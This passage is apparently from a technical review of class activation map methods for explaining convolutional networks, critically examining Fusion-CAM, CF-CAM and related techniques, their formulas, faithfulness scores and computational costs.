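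Recipro-CAM masks positions in the feature maps instead of channels. A 7×7 grid needs 49 runs, whether the layer has 512 channels or 2,048, and each run can start from the stored feature maps. Every position gets its own value, so the method also avoids the fault that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found in methods with one weight per feature map.

A program can mask positions by keeping one and blanking the rest, or by blanking one and keeping the rest. In a CAM architecture, both methods give the same finished map, apart from a constant, because each position adds its own share to the score. The CAM map shows these shares before ReLU, so the 49 runs only reproduce what the classifier weights already provide. In other networks, the two methods can give different maps. If either of two positions is enough for the class, keeping one at a time finds both, while blanking one at a time finds neither.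 If both positions are needed together, the reverse is true.

Masking positions takes more computation as the grid grows. At an earlier layer with 14×14 cells, it takes 196 runs, and each run passes through more of the network.

### Fusion-CAM: combining both kinds of map

Not all the newer methods try to reduce the number of forward passes. Eshghi and colleagues list ScoreCAM++ with the gradient-free methods, which they describe as often computationally demanding or sensitive to mask design. In *Fusion-CAM*, Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026) keep all of Score-CAM's forward passes and add Grad-CAM. They consider gradient maps precise but noisy and incomplete, while Score-CAM maps cover the object but blur its boundaries.

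The program sets the lowest 10% of the Grad-CAM map to zero. It then uses this map and the Score-CAM map as masks, weights each by how far the masked image's score exceeds that of a black image, and adds them. A further masked image provides a weight for the sum. The last step combines the weighted sum, $L_1$, with the weighted Score-CAM map, $L_2$, pixel by pixel:

$$L=S\max(L_1,L_2)+(1-S)\,\frac{L_1+L_2}{2},\qquad S=1-|L_1-L_2|.$$

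When the two maps agree, $S$ is close to 1 and the result is close to the larger value, but it moves towards the average as they diverge. For example, with values of 0.8 and 0.4, $S$ is 0.6 and the result is 0.72.

The formula simplifies to

$$L=\max(L_1,L_2)-\tfrac12(L_1-L_2)^2,$$

which shows that disagreement has little effect unless it is extreme. A difference of 0.3 lowers the result by only 0.045 from the larger value. The two maps are not independent either, because $L_1$ already contains the Score-CAM map. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that the gradient method and the masking method support the same region.

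Dekdegue and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on randomly selected images. On ImageNet, they report these results, with all scores in percent:

| Method | Average Drop | Average Increase | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.32 | 30.15 | 61.19 | 18.23 | 0.028 |
| Score-CAM | 20.13 | 32.85 | 64.90 | 21.13 | 4.036 |
| Group-CAM | 19.29 | 32.25 | 65.48 | 17.86 | 0.498 |
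| Fusion-CAM | 13.25 | 42.25 | 67.12 | 19.26 | 4.219 |

Fusion-CAM has by far the best Average Drop and Average Increase. Its simplest version, which adds the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps, reduces the drop to 17.96%. Removing the weakest values reduces it to 17.10%, and the full method reduces it to 13.25%. Dekdegue and colleagues interpret these gains as greater faithfulness, but taking nearly the maximum of two maps also tends to make the result brighter, and a brighter mask hides less of the image. Reporting the Complexity of the maps would show how much of the gain comes from brightness.

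Fusion-CAM's advantage is much smaller on deletion and insertion, which don't depend on brightness. It scores best on insertion but worse than both Grad-CAM and Group-CAM on deletion. Insertion minus deletion is 47.86 for Fusion-CAM and 47.62 for Group-CAM, which takes about an eighth of the time.

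## Clustering channels and filtering their gradients: CF-CAM

Fusion-CAM needs about two thousand forward passes on ResNet-50 and still uses a gradient. CF-CAM, which He and colleagues proposed in 2025, computes a gradient once, as Grad-CAM does, and then tries to reduce its noise. It groups channels with similar feature maps, averages the gradient within each group and discards the channels that fit no group. Feng and colleagues also cluster channels in Cluster-CAM, but to reduce the number of forward passes. *Study of Coarse-to-Fine Class Activation Mapping Algorithms* (Sun, Shi and Wang, 2023) uses the abbreviation CF-CAM for an unrelated method.

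He and colleagues submitted the first version of their paper on 31 March 2025. A revision submitted on 23 April changed the filter and some of the results. There seems to be no later version, journal publication or public code, so anyone testing CF-CAM has to rebuild it from the formulas. The formulas and scores below come from the first version unless the revision is named.

### Sorting the channels

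CF-CAM starts by measuring how strong each feature map is. Its norm is the square root of the sum of its squared cells:

$$\|A^k\|=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(A^k_{ij})^2}.$$

The "dominant" channels are the quarter with the largest norms, or 512 of 2,048 in the last layer of ResNet-50. CF-CAM keeps these channels and does not change their gradients. He and colleagues give two reasons: clustering fewer channels takes less computation, and the gradients of strong channels vary more from place to place, so smoothing would damage them more.

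The norm does not depend on the class, so a channel that responds strongly to the ribs is dominant in the maps for both "tuberculosis" and "normal", even if its classifier weights are zero. *gScoreCAM* (2022) selects channels by gradient instead. For a version of CLIP with 3,072 channels, it keeps the 300 with the highest gradients, so its selection can change with the user's text query.

CF-CAM groups the other 1,536 channels with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm designed to find groups of any shape. *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise* (Ester, Kriegel and colleagues, 1996) introduced it. DBSCAN has two settings, a radius $\varepsilon$ and a minimum number of points. A point is a core point if at least that many points, counting itself, lie within the radius. Every point within the radius of a core point joins its cluster. If the new member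 is also a core point, the points within its radius join too, and the cluster grows until there are no more to add. Points that join no cluster count as noise.

With a radius of 0.3 and a minimum of three points, the numbers 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 5, 5.1 and 9 contain one cluster, which runs from 1 to 1.6. Its core points are 1.2 and 1.4, because each has a neighbour on both sides within the radius. The numbers 5 and 5.1 are too few to form a cluster, so both are noise, as is 9. Ester and colleagues note that k-means, which Cluster-CAM uses, assigns every point to a group.

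CF-CAM treats each feature map as a point whose coordinates are its 49 cells and computes the distance between every pair:

$$D_{ij}=\|A^i-A^j\|.$$

The radius is the 10th percentile of these distances, and the minimum number of points is $\max(2,\lceil 0.01\,C\rceil)$, where $C$ is the number of channels. For 2,048 channels the minimum is 21. CF-CAM discards the channels that DBSCAN labels as noise.

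These rules adapt to the image, but they always count a tenth of all pairs as close, however different the maps are. If DBSCAN runs on only the 1,536 weaker channels, a channel has about 150 close neighbours on average, seven times the number it needs to be a core point. Clusters also grow by chaining (in the example, 1 and 1.6 share a cluster although they are two radii apart). So most of the weaker channels may well form one big cluster. *DBSCAN Revisited, Revisited* (Schubert, Sander and colleagues, 2017), written by a group that includes all four of DBSCAN's original authors, defends the algorithm's speed, provided its settings are reasonable.

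### From gradients to a map

For each cluster $q$ with the set of channels $C_q$, the program averages the gradients of its members cell by cell:

$$\bar G^{(q)}=\frac{1}{|C_q|}\sum_{k\in C_q}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}.$$

It then smooths this grid with a bilateral filter, which replaces each cell with a weighted average of the cells around it. A neighbour gets less weight the further away it is and the more its value differs. Sharp edges survive because cells on the other side of an edge have very different values, so they get little weight. The settings $\sigma_s=5$ and $\sigma_r=0.1$ control how fast the weight falls with distance and with difference in value.

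All channels in the cluster receive the same smoothed grid $\tilde G^{(q)}$. The program averages it over the $Z$ cells, and computes the ordinary Grad-CAM weight for each dominant channel:

$$a_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\tilde G^{(q)}_{ij}\quad\text{(clustered)},\qquad b_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\quad\text{(dominant)}.$$

A softmax turns the $a_k$ into positive numbers $\tilde a_k$ that add up to 1. A second softmax then covers both kinds of channel:

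$$\omega_k=\frac{e^{\tilde a_k}}{D}\ \text{(clustered)},\qquad \omega_k=\frac{e^{b_k}}{D}\ \text{(dominant)},\qquad D=\sum_{\text{clustered}}e^{\tilde a_j}+\sum_{\text{dominant}}e^{b_j}.$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum $\sum_k\omega_kA^k$ over the channels that remain, followed by ReLU and division by the largest value.

CF-CAM is meant to correct two faults in channel gradients. If a channel is saturated, other channels in its cluster may still have useful gradients, which the average includes. If a channel has a high gradient by accident, averaging dilutes it or DBSCAN removes the channel. CF-CAM needs only one forward and one backward pass, plus the clustering.

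### Results on tuberculosis X-rays

He and colleagues tested the method on the Shenzhen Hospital X-ray Set, which has 662 chest X-rays with descriptions of the diseased regions. They used 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% (about 66 images) for testing. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned to tell tuberculosis from normal lungs reached 87.8% accuracy. For the two Average scores, they kept the top half of the pixels.

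Average Increase here is the mean relative gain in confidence, rather than the usual share of images whose confidence rises. Subtracting Average Drop from it therefore gives the average relative change in confidence. The fourth column of the table shows this difference, which is not among the published scores.

| Method | Average Drop (%) | Average Increase (%) | Average change (%) | Deletion | Insertion |
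|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 29.85 | 2.60 | −27.25 | 0.5871 | 0.7462 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 27.36 | 3.94 | −23.42 | 0.6131 | 0.7266 |
| Score-CAM | 27.85 | 4.10 | −23.75 | 0.6172 | 0.7227 |
| Ablation-CAM | 27.11 | 7.79 | −19.32 | 0.5718 | 0.7523 |
| IS-CAM | 27.09 | 4.66 | −22.43 | 0.6100 | 0.7242 |
| Opti-CAM | 29.42 | 3.46 | −25.96 | 0.6219 | 0.7177 |
| CF-CAM | 26.75 | 4.76 | −21.99 | 0.5584 | 0.7586 |

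CF-CAM has the best Average Drop, deletion and insertion scores. Ablation-CAM has a much better Average Increase, at 7.79%, and still leads in the revised paper, where CF-CAM's value is 5.41%. Average Drop and Average Increase are two parts of the same average change in the network's confidence. When they are combined, Ablation-CAM's maps preserve more confidence than CF-CAM's, although He et al. describe the results as a trade-off because Ablation-CAM's Average Drop is slightly worse.

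CF-CAM's Average Drop is unclear. The first version of the paper has 26.75% in the table and 26.47% in the text, and the revision has 26.97% in the table and 26.47% in the text. The difference matters because at 26.97%, CF-CAM is only 0.12 points ahead of IS-CAM. With 66 test images, an 8-point change in one image's drop would be enough to reverse the order.

The deletion and insertion scores are better evidence for CF-CAM. Insertion minus deletion is 0.200 for CF-CAM, 0.181 for Ablation-CAM, 0.159 for Grad-CAM++ and below 0.12 for the remaining methods. However, the comparison has no confidence intervals or random control, and it leaves out Grad-CAM, the method that CF-CAM modifies.

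He and colleagues also show maps for four patients and compare them with radiologists' readings. For one patient with tuberculosis in the right lung, CF-CAM marked the lower right lung, while all the other methods marked an area near the neck. They attribute the highlighting near the neck to the network's bias towards high-contrast edges unrelated to disease. But if the network has this bias, a faithful map should show it. Covering the neck and checking whether the class score changes would show which map was right.

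### What the ablation tests removed

For two ablation tests in the revision, He and colleagues changed one part of the method and measured the scores again. Removing the norm step raised the Average Drop to 33.19%, worse than every competing method in the table. Changing the clustering algorithm made far less difference.

The obvious interpretation is that strong channels matter and that the treatment of weak ones makes little difference. We would expect this from the formula for the map, because a weak feature map adds little to the sum whatever its weight, and CF-CAM clusters only the weaker three quarters of the channels.

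Removing the norm step may also hurt the result because DBSCAN then clusters the strong channels too. Strong maps tend to lie far from all the others, so DBSCAN would probably discard many of them as noise. If so, the norm step helps mainly by keeping DBSCAN from discarding strong channels.

A useful ablation would keep only the dominant channels and weight them equally. If the resulting map scored as well as CF-CAM, neither the clusters nor the gradients would be contributing much.

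### The gradient in this experiment

In ResNet-50, a CAM architecture, the gradient at the feature maps that enter the final average pooling is the classifier weight divided by 49, so CF-CAM has no gradient noise to filter out.

He and colleagues did find variation, however. They split the channels into a stronger and a weaker half and calculated the standard deviation of each channel's gradient over the grid, which would be zero if the gradient were constant. The standard deviations were as high as 0.04 in the stronger half and mostly below 0.01 in the weaker half.

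The program probably took the output of the last convolution, before the ReLU. This fits the paper's description of the target as the last convolutional layer of the network's final stage. There, the gradient has one fixed value where the unit is active and is zero elsewhere. The fixed value can be larger than the classifier weight divided by 49, because batch normalisation multiplies the gradient by another constant. Grad-CAM++ and Smooth Grad-CAM++ also have different scores in the table, whereas a constant gradient would have made them identical.

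An on/off pattern would also produce the difference between strong and weak channels. If the gradient is $v$ in a share $s$ of the cells and zero in the rest, its standard deviation is

$$v\sqrt{s(1-s)}.$$

For a channel active in one cell of 49, this is $0.14v$, and for a channel active in half the cells it is $0.5v$. Channels that are inactive in most cells would therefore show little variation. He et al. take the histogram as support for treating the two groups differently. Doing so may be sensible, but the histogram does not show that any of the variation is noise.

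### What the filter and the clusters can change

The bilateral filter can have almost no influence on the finished map, whichever layer the program used. The filter is meant to preserve edges in the gradient grid, but the next step averages that grid to a single number, which discards any edges. If the gradient is constant, the filter returns it unchanged. If the gradient varies as in the histogram, most differences between cells are far smaller than $\sigma_r=0.1$, so the filter acts much like an ordinary blur. Blurring moves values between neighbouring cells and leaves their average nearly the same, apart from effects at the border.

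This makes a confusion in the paper less serious than it looks. He and colleagues name bilateral filters in the first version's abstract. In the revised abstract they name Gaussian filters but still credit them with "preserving edge-aware localization", even though a Gaussian filter blurs edges along with everything else.

Running the Gaussian filter along the list of channels in a cluster, instead of over the grid, would matter more because the heatmap would then depend on the channels' arbitrary order. Suppose that three channels in a cluster, X, Y and Z, have gradients of 4, 0 and 0, and that the filter gives each channel half of its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. In the order X, Y, Z, the filter gives Y the value 1 and Z the value 0. In the order X, Z, Y, it gives Y the value 0 and Z the value 1. Swapping Y and Z, together with their connections to the next layer, would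 therefore change the heatmap without changing any of the network's predictions. A filter over the grid, or a plain average over the cluster, does not depend on the order of the channels.

CF-CAM also has the same problem as Cluster-CAM with ordinary (Euclidean) distance, which depends on a map's strength as well as its shape. Two maps that are each weaker than half the radius are always neighbours, wherever their bright cells are. With a radius of 0.5, the maps (0.1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0.1) are neighbours, at a distance of 0.14, although they mark opposite corners. The maps (3, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 0) mark the same corner but are not neighbours, at a distance of 1. CF-CAM may therefore group channels that are alike only in being weak, and discard stronger channels with a distinctive pattern.

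In a network with gradient noise, averaging is the part of CF-CAM most likely to help. If the noise in 21 channels is independent, averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 22% of that in a single channel. But as in Cluster-CAM, averaging also removes real differences between the channel weights in a group.

The two faults that the design is meant to correct also look different once the steps are written out:

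- CF-CAM decides which channels are noise from their feature maps alone. A channel with a wildly wrong gradient stays in if its map resembles others.
- Dominant channels keep their raw gradients. These channels have the most influence on the map, and neither the filter nor the clusters correct them.
- Channels that carry the same evidence often saturate together, and the average of several zero gradients is still zero.

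The softmax gives CF-CAM some protection against saturation. A channel with a gradient of zero gets a value of $e^0=1$ before normalisation, so it remains in the map.

### Softmax of very small numbers

That protection has a drawback. In Grad-CAM, rescaling the map removes the factor 1/49 in the gradient, but CF-CAM applies softmax before rescaling, and softmax depends on the absolute size of its inputs. If these are all close to zero, it gives nearly equal weights.

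The inputs are very small here unless the program rescales the gradients first, which the formulas do not mention. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 for two classes normally starts with a new final layer, and common software draws its weights at random between $-1/\sqrt{2048}$ and $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or about ±0.022. The largest initial gradient is then 0.022/49 = 0.00045. Training changes the weights, but for one dominant channel to get twice the weight of another, their gradients must differ by $\ln 2=0.69$, which takes a difference of 34 between their classifier weights. Even gradients as large as the histogram allows would make little difference. A standard deviation of 0.04 in a channel with half its cells active means an average gradient of 0.04, and $e^{0.04}$ is 1.04.

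For the clustered channels, the double softmax flattens the weights further. If the first softmax runs over channels, $\tilde a_k$ cannot exceed 1/21, because all members of a cluster share the same value and there are normally at least 21 of them. After the second softmax, the weights of two clustered channels can then differ by at most 5%, whatever their gradients are. The text could also mean that the first softmax runs over clusters, with one entry for each. Then a single big cluster would get $\tilde a_k=1$, and each of its weak channels would get $e$ (about 2.7) times the weight of a dominant channel, which is surely not intended.

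If the program follows the formulas, the CF-CAM map is therefore close to the plain average of the feature maps it keeps and hardly depends on the class. Softmax also makes negative weights positive, so the map adds the channels that count against the class to those that count for it.

An example with four dominant channels shows the effect. Each channel has a 7×7 map that is zero except for one cell with the value 10, in a different place for each channel. The classifier weights for "tuberculosis" are 0.02, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.02, and those for "normal" have the opposite signs. The table shows how bright each channel's cell is in the finished map. In the last two columns, noise has changed the four average gradients by −0.14, 0.14, 0.14 and −0.14.

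| Channel | Grad-CAM, tuberculosis | Grad-CAM, normal | CF-CAM, tuberculosis | CF-CAM, normal | Grad-CAM, tuberculosis, noisy | CF-CAM, tuberculosis, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.76 |

Grad-CAM separates the two classes completely, while CF-CAM produces nearly the same map for both, with all four places at full brightness. Under noise, the Grad-CAM map no longer resembles the original, while the CF-CAM map changes only moderately.

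Like CF-CAM, the method in Liang, Li and Jiang's *Generating Self-Attention Activation Maps for Visual Interpretations of Convolutional Neural Networks* uses a softmax over its channel weights. It applies the softmax to the sum of a masking score and terms based on gradients. The masking score comes from probabilities and can range from 0 to 2, so on its own it can make one channel's weight about seven times another's. Liang, Li and Jiang found that multiplying several factors between 0 and 1 flattened the map by shrinking the gap between the highest and lowest values. They call this "weight attenuation" and switched to addition to avoid it.

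### The gradient-noise test

He and colleagues measure robustness by adding Gaussian noise to the gradients at the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 and comparing the maps before and after, using SSIM and mean squared error. They find CF-CAM the most stable of the four gradient-based methods they tested. In the revision, as the standard deviation of the noise goes from 1 to 10, Grad-CAM's SSIM is about 0.2, Grad-CAM++'s falls from about 0.8 to 0.65, and CF-CAM's stays highest throughout.

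The first version reports somewhat higher values, with Grad-CAM falling from 0.4 to 0.2 and Grad-CAM++ and Smooth Grad-CAM++ from about 0.9 to 0.7. It also gives the noise range as 1 to 10, but the text describes jumps in the curves at 0.7 and 0.8, so its actual range was probably 0.1 to 1.

Noise of this size is much larger than the gradient. Averaging over 49 cells reduces noise of 1 to 1/7, or about 0.14, which is still about 300 times the largest initial gradient of 0.00045. Even an average gradient of 0.04, near the top of what the histogram suggests, is less than a third of the remaining noise. Under such noise, Grad-CAM's weights are random in size and sign. Noise ten times stronger multiplies all the weights by ten, but rescaling removes that factor, which would explain why Grad-CAM's SSIM is already so low at the weakest noise in the revision.

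CF-CAM's weights cannot change sign. If 512 dominant channels contributed equally at some location, noise of 1 would typically change their weighted sum by about 0.6%, and noise of 10 by about 11%. Real feature maps are sparser and uneven, so the true changes are probably larger, but the map is still stable because it averages many feature maps, which the noise does not alter.

The good result for Grad-CAM++ has a similar explanation. Its weights cannot be negative either, and each positive gradient $g$ adds $g/(2+g\sum A^k)$. When $g\sum A^k$ is large, this is close to $1/\sum A^k$, so the size of the gradient hardly matters. The order of the methods in the test may therefore only reflect how little each one depends on the gradient when the noise is strong.

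A method that gave every channel the same weight would get a perfect SSIM of 1 at all noise levels, because it uses no gradients. The test cannot distinguish such a method from one that recovers the true gradient from the noise. He et al. also conclude that the explanations are consistent under "input perturbations", although they did not perturb the images.

### How to settle the matter

The argument about the softmax is an inference from the published formulas, and an implementation can differ from them. The class-switch test would settle it by comparing the maps for "tuberculosis" and "normal", first from CF-CAM and then from Grad-CAM as a control. If the softmax makes the weights nearly equal, the two CF-CAM maps will have a correlation close to 1, while the two Grad-CAM maps should differ clearly. The test takes two backward passes per image.

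If the two CF-CAM maps differ clearly, the program must be rescaling the gradients or departing from the formulas in some other way. The stability in the noise test would then deserve more credit. One patient's maps already hint at such a departure. The other methods all marked the area near the neck, which suggests strong features there. An average of the feature maps should mark that area too, but CF-CAM did not. However, CF-CAM may have discarded the channels responsible as outliers, so the example does not settle the question.

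Randomising only the final layer would be a good second check. This is a version of the sanity check that Eshghi and colleagues list among the standard tests. If the softmax makes the weights nearly equal, the CF-CAM map will barely change after this randomisation.

A map that does not depend on the class, such as Eigen-CAM's, can still be useful. He and colleagues credit Eigen-CAM with robustness to classification errors and adversarial noise. But Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Size Doesn't Fit All* that it can highlight whatever is dominant in the image. The same tendency would explain how CF-CAM could do well on deletion and insertion. In a chest X-ray, the places with the strongest features may be places where any change affects the network.

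He and colleagues want to extend CF-CAM to models that combine several kinds of data and to real-time systems. They also say that adapting it to other network depths and tasks will first require more theoretical work on how the fineness of the clustering relates to the meaning of the clusters. A VGG16, where real gradient noise can occur, would be a good next test. Adding the noise to the images would then show whether averaging within clusters removes it.

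### Fading channels instead of dropping them

Methods published since CF-CAM filter at other stages. In Fusion-CAM, Dekdegue and colleagues remove the weakest pixels from the finished Grad-CAM map, which clears faint background but cannot correct a wrong channel weight. SSG-CAM, as Sahar and colleagues describe it, smooths the gradients with a Gaussian kernel. In a CAM architecture, those gradients would already be the same at every position in a channel.

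Sahar and colleagues' own method, ADAPT-CAM, uses the gradient itself to judge which channels to trust. For each channel it computes the gradient energy $E_k$, which is the sum of the squared gradients, and a curvature term $Q_k$, which measures how quickly the gradient changes, weighted by the activations. The first factor in the channel's weight is approximately

$$\alpha_k\approx\Big(1+\lambda\,\frac{Q_k}{E_k}\Big)^{-p}.$$

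If the gradient changes quickly around the current features, it poorly predicts the effect of larger changes, so the channel gets less weight. The program calculates $\lambda$ and $p$ separately for each image. It later ranks the channels by their contribution, finds the point after which channels add little, and gradually reduces the weight of lower-ranked channels without removing any completely. CF-CAM, by contrast, applies an all-or-nothing rule to outliers.

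Sahar and colleagues report results that match or beat those of established methods on ImageNet and on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. The curvature term need not measure noise, however. They explain the softmax probability, which is curved even in a CAM architecture. For two classes with classifier weights $w^1_k$ and $w^2_k$, working out the derivatives gives

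$$\frac{Q_k}{E_k}=\kappa\,\frac{\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}}{|w^1_k-w^2_k|},$$

where $\kappa$ is the same for all channels and cancels when the program calculates $\lambda$. If two channels separate the classes equally well, the formula takes more weight away from the one that is more active in the image, although no unit has switched and neither gradient is noisy.

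## What the extra computation buys

He et al. present CF-CAM as a compromise between fast gradient methods and slow gradient-free ones. CF-CAM took 0.7 seconds per map, compared with 0.014 for Grad-CAM++ and 9.3 for Score-CAM. These times depend heavily on the hardware and implementation, so counting how many times each method runs the network is a safer starting point.

### Counting passes

The table gives the counts for the last layer of ResNet-50, with 2,048 channels and a 7×7 grid. The counts include the first forward pass, which produces the feature maps.

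| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Part of the network in each extra pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, Eigen-CAM | 1 | 0 | None |
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, HiResCAM, CF-CAM | 1 | 1 | From the score back to the last feature maps |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ (5 copies) | 6 | 5 | All of it forwards, the last part backwards |
| Cluster-CAM (6 groups) | 7 | 0 | All of it |
| Recipro-CAM | 50 | 0 | From the last feature maps to the score |
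| Integrated Grad-CAM (50 steps) | 51 | 50 | All of it forwards, the last part backwards |
| Opti-CAM ($n$ steps) | $n+1$ | $n$ | All of it in both directions |
| Ablation-CAM | 2,049 | 0 | From the last feature maps to the score |
| Score-CAM | 2,050 | 0 | All of it |
| IS-CAM (10 mask strengths) | about 20,000 | 0 | All of it |

Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM use nearly the same number of passes but need very different amounts of computation. In ResNet-50, each Score-CAM pass takes about 4 billion multiplications. An Ablation-CAM pass needs only the spatial average and the linear layer, which takes about 2 million multiplications for 1,000 classes (2,048 × 1,000). All 2,048 Ablation-CAM passes together therefore take about as many multiplications as one ordinary forward pass.

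The saving is smaller in VGG16, whose three fully connected layers have about 124 million weights. Removing each of its 512 channels in turn takes about as many multiplications as four full passes, which is still far fewer than Score-CAM uses.

The number of passes a method needs can predict its relative speed fairly well. gScoreCAM scores about a tenth of CLIP's channels, and Eshghi and colleagues report that it is about eight times faster than Score-CAM. They report a factor of 148 for Recipro-CAM. Based on the counts in the table, fewer passes would account for a factor of 41, and shorter passes could account for the rest. They ask future papers to state the number of forward and backward passes for every method, which would help because most papers report only times.

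### The times in the CF-CAM paper

He and colleagues used one RTX 3090 graphics card and processed one image at a time, at 224×224 pixels.

| Method | Milliseconds per image | Multiple of Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 13.6 | 1 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 15.5 | 1.1 |
| Opti-CAM | 136 | 10 |
| IS-CAM | 175 | 13 |
| CF-CAM | 712 | 52 |
| Ablation-CAM | 8,783 | 645 |
| Score-CAM | 9,277 | 681 |

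CF-CAM is about 13 times faster than Score-CAM but 52 times slower than Grad-CAM++ and 5 times slower than Opti-CAM. It runs the network no more often than Grad-CAM++, so clustering and filtering must take about 700 of its 712 milliseconds. When He and colleagues skipped the norm step and clustered all 2,048 channels instead of 1,536, the time rose to 1,126 milliseconds.

Much of CF-CAM's running time is probably avoidable. Computing the distances between 1,536 feature maps of 49 cells each takes about 58 million multiplications, less than 2% of a forward pass. A more efficient implementation might bring CF-CAM close to the speed of Grad-CAM++.

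The 175 milliseconds that He and colleagues report for IS-CAM is hard to believe. IS-CAM extends Score-CAM by scoring each mask at several strengths, so it should be slower than Score-CAM. At Score-CAM's rate of about 4.5 milliseconds per pass, 175 milliseconds is enough for 39 passes, whereas IS-CAM with ten strengths would need about 93 seconds. *F-CAM* (2021) reports 99 seconds for a ResNet on a Tesla P100, an older card, with ten strengths and 32 images per batch. The program that He and colleagues used may have scored only a few of the masks, in which case their faithfulness scores for IS-CAM also describe a reduced version of the method.

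If each of Opti-CAM's optimization steps took as long as a Grad-CAM++ map, its 136 milliseconds would cover only about ten steps. Stopping the search that early could explain some of its weak scores. Smooth Grad-CAM++ has to process several noisy copies of the image, but it took only 1.8 milliseconds longer than Grad-CAM++, less than half the time of a forward pass. The program may have run the copies as one batch.

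Batching would speed up Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM the most. A single small image leaves much of a graphics card idle, and the masked images do not depend on one another, so a program can process dozens at once. Fernandez (2020) measured 305 milliseconds for Score-CAM in the software library *TorchCAM*, running ResNet-18 on a laptop with an RTX 2070 Max-Q. ResNet-18 has 512 channels, so each pass took about 0.6 milliseconds. ResNet-50 has four times as many channels and needs a little over twice the computation per pass, so the same laptop would take roughly 3 seconds. The RTX 3090 is several times faster, so batching might bring Score-CAM down to a second or less and remove most of CF-CAM's speed advantage.

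### Ablation-CAM without extra passes

Ablation-CAM took 4.3 milliseconds per channel in this test, almost as long as a Score-CAM pass. The program therefore probably reran the whole network for every channel, although in a CAM architecture it did not have to rerun anything. The class score there is a constant plus one term per channel, so setting channel $k$ to zero removes its term and leaves the others unchanged:

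$$S_c-S_c^{(k)}=w^c_k\bar A^k.$$

The first forward pass already provides the average $\bar A^k$ of every feature map, so one multiplication per channel replaces 2,048 further passes.

The shortcut also works when the target is a probability. The program uses the formula to compute every class score without channel $k$, then applies softmax. Suppose there are two classes, the first score leads by 2 points, and channel $k$ accounts for 0.5 of that lead. Removing the channel reduces the lead to 1.5, and the first class's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.82.

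If a program removes the channel slightly earlier, at the output of ResNet-50's last convolution, the formula needs a small change. The remaining steps before pooling operate on each channel separately, so only that channel's average changes. The program can recompute that average without running the other layers.

### Times on other hardware

Two other sources also find Score-CAM much slower than Grad-CAM++, but by a far smaller factor.

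| Source | Graphics card | Network | Grad-CAM++ (ms) | Score-CAM (ms) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | RTX 3090 | ResNet-50 | 13.6 | 9,277 | 681 |
| Dekdegue and colleagues | GeForce 1080 Ti | ResNet-50 | 46 | 4,036 | 88 |
| Fernandez | RTX 2070 Max-Q (laptop) | ResNet-18 | 5.2 | 305 | 58 |

Fernandez's times exclude the first forward pass. The 1080 Ti is older and slower than the RTX 3090, yet it ran Score-CAM on the same network in less than half the time, which suggests that the programs differ more than the cards do. Dekdegue and colleagues report 4.0 seconds for Score-CAM on ImageNet photographs and 1.9 seconds on the plant pictures of PlantVillage in the same study. The network and the image size were the same, so the reason for the difference is not obvious.

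Which of two methods is faster can also depend on the hardware. In Fernandez's tests on MobileNetV3, a small network for phones, Score-CAM took 35 milliseconds on the graphics card and Smooth Grad-CAM++ took 77. On the laptop's main processor, Score-CAM took 679 milliseconds and Smooth Grad-CAM++ took 156.

For ResNet-18, the original CAM took 0.11 milliseconds after the forward pass and Grad-CAM took 3.7. ResNet-18 has a CAM architecture, so the two finished maps should be identical at the layer before pooling. Anyone explaining such a network can read the weights from the classifier and skip the backward pass.

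### What the slower methods gain

Each paper's comparison of Grad-CAM and Score-CAM shows what Score-CAM gained from an extra forward pass for every channel under one protocol. Times and faithfulness scores from different papers should not be ranked together. The table gives the Average Drop on ImageNet, in percent.

| Source | Network | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poppi and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 32.99 | 8.61 | 24.4 |
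| Dekdegue and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 26.32 | 20.13 | 6.2 |
| Dekdegue and colleagues | VGG-16 | 16.88 | 16.00 | 0.9 |
| Dekdegue and colleagues | MobileNet | 47.98 | 30.95 | 17.0 |

Score-CAM does better every time, but the size of the improvement is unpredictable. For ResNet-50, it is four times larger in one study than in the other, a difference of 18 points between the two protocols. That is more than any of the improvements Dekdegue and colleagues measured, which range from 0.9 to 17 points depending on the network.

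Studies disagree on whether Score-CAM does better than Grad-CAM on deletion and insertion, which, unlike Average Drop, do not favour brighter maps. It did better on both in tests by Poppi and colleagues, but worse on both in tests by Jung and Oh. In Dekdegue and colleagues' ImageNet test, it did better on insertion and worse on deletion. Score-CAM also did worse than Grad-CAM++ on both metrics in a comparison by He and colleagues.

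Dekdegue and colleagues' results also include an unintended control. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM should give the same finished map at the last layer of ResNet-50, so any gap between their scores comes from something other than the published methods, such as a different choice of layer. The next table gives insertion minus deletion, in percentage points, on the six datasets.

| Dataset | XGrad-CAM minus Grad-CAM | Score-CAM minus Grad-CAM |
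|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| PlantVillage | 10.7 | 16.5 |
| Plant Leaves | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| PlantK | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Apple Disease | 8.2 | 6.5 |

Score-CAM's gain is larger than the gap between the supposedly identical methods on only three of the six datasets. The gain may well be real on PASCAL VOC, but the evidence on ImageNet is too weak to justify a hundredfold increase in computing time.

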